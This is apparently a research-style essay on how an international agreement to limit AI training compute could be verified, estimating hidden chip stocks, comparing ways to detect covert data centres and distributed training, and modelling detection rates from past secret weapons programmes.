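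The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The post's author replied that this figure does not account for detection, which presumably means monitors might find some of the chips later. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

The scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project assumes a smaller stock. One of its authors, answering a reader's question, puts it at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's account, 1.5% of existing chips stay hidden, which would be about 3 million if the percentage refers to the whole world. According to the follow-up post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain.

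| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3% | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | 5% | Chips that would remain untraced after further work |
| Plan A supplement, as a reader quotes it | Median 1.5 million | 0.1 to 1.4% | Chips that China could divert in the year before a deal |
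| Plan A scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | Chips in the covert project |

The shares in Plan A look low compared with the smuggling record. Three percent of the 2029 stock would be six million H100-equivalents. However, much of the smuggling so far has led to indictments or press investigations, and the supplement counts only what a state could take without leaving clear evidence. Enforcement has also been weaker than Plan A assumes, though it may now be tightening. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite.

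### Taking or making chips after an agreement

Once an agreement is in force, the parties can follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would also bar transfers outside this system by default and halt production at any factory that the monitors could not track.

They think this is feasible because so few companies can do the essential steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. The memory itself comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. To make frontier chips in secret, a state would have to obtain or reproduce all of this. The factory would be so large and complex that Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret production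 infeasible today and probably for some years. Finished chips are easier to hide, because they need only a building and draw no power until someone switches them on.

China already makes its own AI chips, including Huawei's, in factories that other governments know about. Those factories could still report fewer chips than they make. To catch that, monitors would need access to the production lines, not just to the companies that supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

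If chip production continues, losing track of even a small share could matter. Growth from about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 200 million at the start of 2029 means adding more than 60 million a year. If one in a thousand of these went to a hidden project, it would gain at least 60,000 a year, several times the 10,000 in the earlier examples. Sales records alone would not prevent this. Megaspeed's chips had a known buyer, and the shortfall was discovered only when someone compared the company's imports with the chips on site.

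Secret production could become more practical as methods improve, because a violator could then use simpler chips from a smaller factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then the factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied, so hidden data centres would become a problem for monitors before hidden factories did.

### What a hidden stock buys

A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents is large enough to break a training limit. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in six days and 10^27, the highest threshold proposed for a ban, in two months. These runs would take longer if the owner had to spread the chips over many sites.

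A decisive lead would take far longer, because the project would also have to do its own research with much less compute than a leading developer. The follow-up post's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The pace of progress would then be proportional to compute to the power 0.78, the base-10 logarithm of 6. Gan's model uses a power of 0.5, so the same cut slows progress only 3.2-fold, which is just below the interval and more favourable to the violator.

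The estimate covers only a tenfold reduction, but the same relation may hold over a wider range. If so, a secret project would need the following number of years to make one year of full-speed progress.

| Project's research compute, relative to a leading developer's | Gan's square root | 3.5-fold slowdown per tenfold cut | 6-fold | 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
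| One tenth | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| One thirtieth | 5.5 | 6.4 | 14 | 22 |
| One hundredth | 10 | 12 | 36 | 64 |

One reader of Plan A asked why its covert project takes until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when developers racing openly would have got there about a year after the pause in 2030. Its authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. The table gives a fourteenfold slowdown for a project with a thirtieth of a leading developer's compute. If the project has 500,000 chips, the leading developer would have 15 million for research. This seems plausible, since the scenario has about 100 million chips worldwide doing AI research and development.

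The same number of hidden chips would have been much more dangerous at the end of 2025. On the estimates used earlier, a leading developer then had roughly 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents for research, so a project with all 660,000 smuggled chips would have had about half as much. By the central estimate, it could have made a year's progress in about 20 months. In practice, the chips were spread among many buyers, and a government would have had to gather them without attracting attention. Even so, Plan A's protection depends largely on the assumption that declared compute grows about tenfold before the deal while the hidden stock stays below a million.

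The sixfold figure is very uncertain. According to the follow-up post, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are currently improving.

### Leaked methods and a world with fewer chips

The slowdown would be smaller if the hidden project did not have to do all its own research. Under Plan A it would get a great deal of help, because public research would include training code and model designs, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI. If published methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, then after three years 500,000 hidden chips could do work that would take 13.5 million today.

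This is why Plan A relies mainly on adding chips. The plan also expects some advances to be hard to pass on, such as large collections of training tasks, or software and hardware designed together. Methods that work well only in very large runs would help permitted projects and do little for a small hidden one. The follow-up post lists how to encourage such methods as a topic for further research. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some important past advances were of this kind.

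A reader of the post asked what would stop the secret project from working out the forbidden methods itself. Nobody in the discussion replied. The objection is serious because 8 H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations Barnett studied, and a secret project would have many thousands of times that number.

The same reader argued that the hardware might already be more than enough. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as the reader assumes, it matches one H100, and a stock of 1.5 million could run well over a million systems of that size. Nobody knows how to write such a system, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. But if someone found a method anywhere near that efficient, a shortage of chips would hardly slow a covert project. The post's author thought this was a reason to limit methods rather than compute, because methods, unlike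 chips, spread to hidden projects.

The value of a hidden stock also depends on how many chips everyone else has. One of Plan A's authors thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage if permitted projects had many millions, but might give a lot if the other parties had dismantled theirs. After ten years, the hidden project might have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research, while permitted research had made no progress. The author does not think it is obvious which world would be safer.

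Defenders of dismantling reply that a hidden project could not obtain new chips once the industry that makes them was gone. They add that, in most accounts, the project would have to build robots, factories and weapons to gain military power, and that other states would probably notice this in a world with little advanced computing. They make an exception for an AI so capable that it could produce decisive weapons without any industrial build-up.

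## What reveals a hidden data centre

A working chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which its owner has to remove from the building. A monitor can therefore look for a large power supply or large cooling equipment, both of which grow with the number of chips. An H100-equivalent needs roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the server, so the 500,000 in Plan A's covert project would draw about 500 megawatts (MW). If they were all at one site, it would be the fifth-largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's map of the world's biggest.

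The same chips could instead be split among 50 sites of 10,000 or 500 sites of 1,000. Each site would be harder to notice, but there would be more to find, and discovering one might lead to others. Every site also leaves records and witnesses, because someone sold the chips and someone else installed them.

### Cooling and power

Satellites can photograph a site without the host country's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, a line of diesel backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images with a resolution of ten metres show cleared land and new buildings, but an analyst needs a resolution of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit.

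Commercial images cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Photographing all of China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $140 million, which a major power could afford even if it had no satellites of its own. Cloud can delay the search, and once analysts have the images, they must decide which of a very large number of buildings to examine more closely.

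The three features are not always visible. In China, substations are often indoors. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but for now it is a serious exception to any rule that relies on seeing cooling equipment.

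Thermal images record heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising for finding concealed sites because heat is difficult to mask. Commercial thermal images are still coarse. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images from space, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows the cooling systems and substations of a very large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin mines are also buildings full of hot chips, so a thermal image may reveal a data centre without showing whether it is used for AI.

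Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and see a building from the side. But they need access to the airspace, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the states most likely to run large hidden sites can refuse it.

Power records show how much electricity a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, whereas a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. The same is true of cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. In the United States, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

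It is less clear whether a monitor can get these records. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the monitor needs the local utility's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues say a state can monitor energy use without the other side's consent, because spies could obtain grid data or the state could place its own measuring devices. A site with its own power plant would not appear in a utility's records, but the plant may be visible. In spring 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

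### From 100,000 chips to 100

Both signals weaken as sites get smaller, but at different rates. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for each method's "breaking point", the site size at which it stops working.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of cooling equipment | Smelters, chip factories, the biggest bitcoin mines |
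| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, on a small building | Bitcoin mines, industrial plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized commercial premises |

The visible signs of a data centre change most between 10,000 chips and 1,000. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a site with 10,000 chips will often have them and a site with 1,000 will not. They would also look out of place at the larger site, which needs only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

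A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that hotels and supermarkets have on the roof or beside the building. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. Its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings, and nothing visible from outside distinguishes it.

The number of possible sites grows at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 MW, but there are far too many above 100 kW, and that count leaves out the shops, hospitals and cold stores that use as much power.

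The evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres as small as 10 MW comes from a single experiment. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They do not state how many sites above 10 MW it was tested on.

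Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which detection fails could be nearer 3,000 chips than 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the experiment sets no lower limit and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they give no rate of false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce thousands of false leads in a country with several million commercial buildings.

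These breaking points assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A developer with only 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the two strictest proposed bans within a month. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to declare any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites have been shown to find reliably.

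More computing power will also fit below the limit as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect heat. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW for its computing equipment, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. At that ratio, 10 MW would support nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, and each doubling of efficiency would double that number.

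### What open searches have found

Epoch AI runs the largest public search. In late 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than the peak electricity demand of New York City. Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 it had found 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 79%), about three times the share it had found a year earlier.

Most of these searches began with company announcements, news reports, social media posts or commercial databases. When researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

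The survey is therefore weak evidence about secret sites. Most owners did not hide their sites, most of the sites are in the United States, and the average one has about 157 MW, far above the size at which detection becomes difficult. The half of the world's compute missing from the survey also doesn't show how much a determined search would miss, because Epoch AI generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. It warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

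Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size fairly well. Cooling is a useful clue to a site's power, which indicates how much compute it has, as Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features such as the number and width of a unit's fans to predict how much heat the unit can remove. The specifications suggest that the true capacity could be twice or half the prediction. In practice, the estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources, though Epoch AI had used some of those values to tune the model.

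Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error than usual. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. An ordinary error, such as overestimating the number of chips by a factor of two, matters less. It halves the estimated time for a training run, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

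The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar view in its 2026 study of the Colossus and Ajman data centres. The analyst estimated that a substation at Colossus could supply about 150 MW, because it was about as large as a neighbouring one with that published capacity. The local utility's announcements matched this estimate. Estimates for the whole site, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

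Images were much better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch, because a finished building may look too generic to identify and changes little afterwards. The study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It leaves automated searching to future research, mainly because data centres are hard to tell from other industrial buildings and a program would need many images to learn the difference.

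A monitor should start collecting images before the parties sign an agreement. Analysts can then look back through the archive to see a suspicious building's foundations, which can show how many rows of computers it was meant to hold. This would help most with sites built shortly before the agreement, when a violator would have the strongest reason to build.

### Following the chips instead

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes relying mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain, and less on searching for secret buildings. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a monitor could reliably detect covert data centres, and they expect better methods of distributed training to let many separate sites work as one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors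 would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

Future chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was near the server. The method works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough.

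Chip tracking works best for chips that have not yet been made. For chips already sold, a monitor has to reconstruct the sales from company accounts, customs data and bank records. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and requiring banks to flag large purchases. Exporting countries already hold some of this information. But these records may not show which building houses the chips, and a company that stockpiles or resells chips could produce records much like those of a covert project.

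Local permits can help reveal a data centre. In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. A state running a secret project would presumably not publish such a permit, but it would still have to buy transformers, chillers and other specialised equipment. A monitor could ask the suppliers for their records.

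Chip tracking and searching for buildings complement each other. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip stays under control, the monitor has to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. The monitor has to keep searching if some new chips escape control.

### People, intelligence and the case for layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, trust satellites even less. They treat satellite images, supplier records and open sources only as supplements, because a capable state could evade them. To find hidden data centres, they would rely mainly on each chip's history, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

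Inspectors would track chips from the factory until their destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. Chips could also need a renewed licence to keep working, which would make a hidden site useless even if nobody found it. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could support this, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features.

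Whistleblowing and interviews rely on the number of people involved. Published contributor lists for large models include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably omit the people who built and maintained the data centres. Whistleblowing works only if employees know what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie, and have a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings with inspectors, which would also make it harder for a government to silence its staff. Interviews might catch people who don't want to inform, because people who agree to lie may contradict each other.

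The target state has to allow these meetings. A tip can also be wrong, since staff at a lawful military computing centre would see much the same secrecy, guards and racks of chips as staff at a forbidden one. A covert project could also manage with fewer people than a company that serves millions of customers, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that it would still need some people, such as managers and construction workers, but they say it is unclear how reliable all these methods are.

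Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer networks without consent. Intercepted internet traffic is probably a weak signal, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre and the rest looks like any business's traffic. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm that a suspected site contains computers, even if the site is underground. But they have to be close to it, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useless for a wide search.

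The nuclear record gives some support for relying on national intelligence to find hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspections. But other countries cannot easily check secret evidence, so a state might be sure of a violation long before it could persuade anyone else.

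Since each method can fail, Baker and colleagues want several that fail for different reasons. If chip records, whistleblowers and intelligence each had a 50% chance of missing a project, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the failures might not be independent, because a security service that vets staff and watches them closely would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. Chip records would not share that weakness, so they are a valuable addition to the other three.

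The supplementary methods are more useful together than alone. To hide a site from satellites, a state may need an unusual building, and unusual buildings require specialised contractors who might talk. But combining methods protects an agreement only if they cover every way of breaking it. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so good monitoring of declared data centres does little to compensate for a poor search for hidden ones.

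### Training spread over many small sites

Physical searches rely on the assumption that a large training run needs a large site. Newer methods weaken that assumption by letting separate groups of chips exchange results less often and in compressed form. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from modelling that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only sites below every proposed registration limit.

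Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an unregistered site could have up to 16 H100s, which together draw around 20 kilowatts. Even a site with 100 chips has no distinctive appearance or power use, so satellites and electricity records would be almost useless for finding it. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

The cost of spreading a training run across sites rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost under $2 million for 10^24 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26, roughly two thousand times as much for a hundred times the computing. A small violation can therefore avoid needing a conspicuously large data centre at little cost, but a large one needs so many chips that other signals grow stronger.

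The estimates for large runs are uncertain. The largest published distributed training run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, and the model's main assumptions come from experiments with no more than 16 groups of chips. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP much less so. Google and others are still working on distributed training, and new methods could make it more efficient.

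In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit to the draft rule, which originally counted only the speed of the chips at a site. The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because it limits the size of the model a site can work on, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster that exceeds either limit would have to be registered. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay well below both.

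The new rule would force a violator to run about five times as many sites. MIRI's post estimates that this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman's paper estimates an increase of about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. A government could afford either, so the rule would help mainly because more sites require more purchases, buildings and people, any of which could expose the project.

Rewards could encourage some of those people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would apply the same scheme to illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending it to unauthorised training runs. But a government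 that runs a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the other parties would probably have to fund the reward.

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends the last four in the table.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
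| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Medium | Medium | Low |

None of the six is rated highly against a state. Rahman nevertheless concludes that chip registries, the memory limit, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make it possible to monitor distributed training again. Chip registries are particularly useful because distributed training wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total. They are weakest against unregistered older chips, which can work alongside newer ones in the same run.

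The low rating for whistleblowers conflicts with MIRI's post, which argues that a violator could never be sure that the technicians who maintain tens of thousands of sites would stay silent. The two differ partly because Rahman has in mind a programme run by a single country, which cannot easily reach people inside a foreign state's project, whereas a treaty could give inspectors the right to meet them. MIRI's argument is persuasive for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but a run just above the lowest proposed ban would need only a handful of small sites, so very few people would have to keep the secret.

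## How long a secret project might last before discovery

A hidden project has to escape every method of detection for as long as it runs, so even a weak method may reveal it eventually. To estimate how long that would take, a monitor can assume that the chance of discovery is roughly the same every month.

### From a monthly rate to a length of time

Let h be the monitoring rate, the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce while a violation is under way. To stay hidden for t months, a project has to escape discovery on every single day of them. Multiplying all those daily chances together gives:

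chance of staying hidden for t months = e^(−ht)

If monitors discover secret projects at a constant rate of 3% a month, a project has about a 70% chance of staying hidden for a year (e^(−0.36), where e is about 2.718), so monitors would find about 30% of such projects within a year. They would find half within about 23 months (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.03). The average time to discovery is longer, about 33 months, because a few projects would stay hidden for many years.

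| Monitoring rate | Median time to discovery | Found within 3 days | Within 290 days | Within 580 days | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 69 months | 0.1% | 9% | 17% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% a month | 23 months | 0.3% | 25% | 44% | 66% | 97% |
| 10% a month | 7 months | 1% | 61% | 85% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

The first four periods are the breakout times worked out earlier for 10,000 chips. The first is for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and the other three are for a run of 10^26 FLOP alone, with experiments, and with both experiments and construction. Ten years is roughly the time needed to gain a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that the 1.5% of chips hidden in Plan A would need more than a decade to produce one. A monitor with a 3% chance of detecting a project each month would almost certainly find one that lasted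 that long, but would have almost no chance of catching the three-day run of 10^24 FLOP in progress. It could stop that run only by finding the chips beforehand.

The monthly chance of discovery would probably change over time. Construction is easier to see than a finished building, so the chance might be 6% a month during 18 months of building and 1% a month afterwards. Monitors would then find two thirds of projects before the computers were running, and 11% of the rest in the following year. A state that built its site before the agreement would face only the lower rate.

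The rate of discovery could also rise with time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expects hidden computing power to shrink as staff and leaders change, someone has second thoughts, and intelligence agencies gather more evidence. Another suggests that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a long project would have to buy replacements, which would give monitors another chance to notice it.

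### Searching for a site and recognising it

Even weak evidence of training accumulates quickly at a site whose electricity meter is already monitored. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines five-minute stretches of power use for signs of training. The test wrongly flags about 1% of stretches when no training is taking place. When an operator varies the work to disguise a run, the test flags 8 to 20% of stretches for the runs that are hardest to detect. A day has 288 stretches, so even at 8% it would flag about 23 of them, compared with about three at a site with no training. Other kinds of work can resemble training and trigger the test, so a flag still needs investigation.

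A hidden site has no such meter, and most of the delay comes from searching for the site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers covert computers that share the power supply of a larger business. It counts the American sites that could host them and calculates how many an inspector would have to visit at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If a project has k sites and inspectors visit a share s of all possible hosts, the probability that they miss every site is about (1 − s)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, they would have to visit 95% of the hosts if the project had one site, 26% if it had ten, and 3% if it had 100. Visiting 1% of the hosts each month would give them about a 1% chance each month of finding any given hidden site, assuming they recognise a site when they visit it. With 100,000 possible hosts, that would take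 1,000 visits a month.

The same paper sets the goal of finding a project while its computing still has value, and treats the required chance of detection as largely a political choice. According to the paper, a rational violator cheats only if the gain multiplied by the chance of escape exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The 290-day run, with a 3% chance of discovery each month, has a 25% chance of being discovered overall, so a rational violator would cheat if the gain were worth more than a third of the penalty.

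### Why several sources may be worth less than their sum

Discovery rates from independent sources add up. If chip records, staff and foreign intelligence would each reveal a secret project at a rate of 1% a month, the combined rate is 3% a month.

Adding the detection rates of the three sources can mislead if the sources fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the violator's security service is good enough to defeat all three, and a 50% chance that it is ordinary, in which case each source detects the project at a rate of 2% a month. The average combined rate is still 3% a month. If the sources were independent, 34% of projects would still be hidden after three years and 3% after ten. In this example, 56% would still be hidden after three years and 50% after ten.

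Finding nothing for a long time is also less reassuring in this case. If a project exists and nobody has found it after three years, the chance that it has the better kind of security has risen from 50% to 90%. Further months of the same monitoring would then add little to the chance of finding it.

### Six secret weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes are the best evidence of how long states can keep large projects secret. The starting dates below are approximate, because governments made the decisions in secret and later accounts differ. "Suspicion" means the first known sign that led outsiders to suspect the programme, and "firm finding" means evidence strong enough to act on.

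| Programme | Start | First suspicion | Firm finding | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Biopreparat (biological weapons) | 1973 | 1979, after an anthrax outbreak | October 1989 | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | By 1989, from purchases abroad | June and July 1991 | A defector and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iran's enrichment, up to the Natanz plant | 1985 (the plant about 2000) | Early 1990s, from purchases abroad | August 2002 to February 2003 | An exile group's announcement, then satellite images and a visit |
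| North Korea's uranium enrichment | About 1997 | About 1999, from attempted purchases | November 2010 | North Korea showed the plant to American visitors |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | About 2003, from contacts with North Korea | Spring 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | About 2007 | September 2009 | Western intelligence |

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet Union set up soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

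International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre while secret work went on in other buildings there. Western officials noticed Iraq buying parts for centrifuges but mostly missed its main effort, which used large electromagnets to enrich uranium. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away, and Iraq admitted to the programme the following month. Without the war, the programme might have remained secret for much longer.

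North Korea's uranium enrichment plant was at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that other countries had watched by satellite for decades. American officials had accused North Korea of enriching uranium in 2002, but outsiders learned what the plant looked like only when the country invited the physicist Siegfried Hecker to see it. His hosts said it contained 2,000 centrifuges.

American analysts noticed the building at Al Kibar in satellite images before they knew what it was for. Photographs of the interior convinced them in 2007 that it was a reactor, a few months before Israel bombed the site. The IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. American officials said they had watched Fordow for several years before they were confident, in 2009, that it was an enrichment plant.

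Based on these dates, firm findings came about 11 years after the start on average, and first suspicions after about four. If the discovery rate is constant, it is usually estimated by dividing the number of findings by the total time hidden. Six findings in 64 years gives 0.8% a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.5% that accounts only for the small sample. The rate for first suspicions is about 2% a month.

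The starting point also matters. Counting Iran's first enrichment effort from construction at Natanz, instead of from the decision to enrich, cuts its time to discovery from 17 years to two and raises the estimated rate for firm findings to 1%. For a secret AI project, the count would start early, like the 17-year one, if an agreement banned secret preparations, and late if it banned only the final training run.

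### Suspicion, proof and the programmes nobody found

The seven years between suspicion and proof are a serious problem for a monitor, because detection delay lasts until it has a finding it is prepared to act on. A monitor could act sooner on weaker evidence, but suspicion is often wrong. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors who visited the following year found empty tunnels. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war partly because they wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes.

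Routine inspections of declared sites did not uncover any of the six programmes. The evidence came mostly from defectors, exiles and intelligence agencies, and inspectors then confirmed it. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA gained better tools. Since 1997, states have been able to accept an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Baker notes that it makes it politically much easier to investigate suspected secret sites.

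The agency also began to analyse dust for traces of nuclear material. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there.

These changes probably improved the odds of discovery, but the six cases cannot show by how much, because none took place under a fully applied Additional Protocol. Iran followed the protocol voluntarily from late 2003 until February 2006. According to the IAEA's reading of satellite images, construction at Fordow stopped in 2004 and resumed in 2006. The timing suggests the stronger inspections may have deterred Iran, though other explanations are possible.

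Baker finds that the nuclear programmes missed by the older inspection system were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This is less reassuring for AI, because those programmes needed many years, which gave even a slow monitor time to find them. A monitor with a 0.8% chance of detecting a project each month would find only 7% of AI projects within 290 days.

The table omits undiscovered programmes, which makes monitoring look better than it was. South Korean scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and this became known only in 2004, when the government reported it under its new Additional Protocol. If the government had stayed silent, the experiments might still be unknown. Adding two undiscovered programmes of 20 years each would lower the estimated discovery rate from 0.8% to 0.5% a month.

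The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the best-known cases tend to be large programmes that lasted for years, while a project that an intelligence agency stopped at the planning stage may never become public. Six famous cases are therefore a poor sample, and the 0.8% rate is best treated as a rough indication that discovery has often taken years.

### How far the record carries over to AI

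A large AI project would use far more electricity than a modern enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year needs on the order of 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 H100s, while 10,000 H100s need a hundred times more. Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment plants needed far more power than centrifuge plants do. The main one, at Tarmiya, had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s, yet foreign analysts failed to recognise its purpose. They had much poorer satellite images than analysts have now, and they had no reason to look for a method that other countries had abandoned decades earlier.

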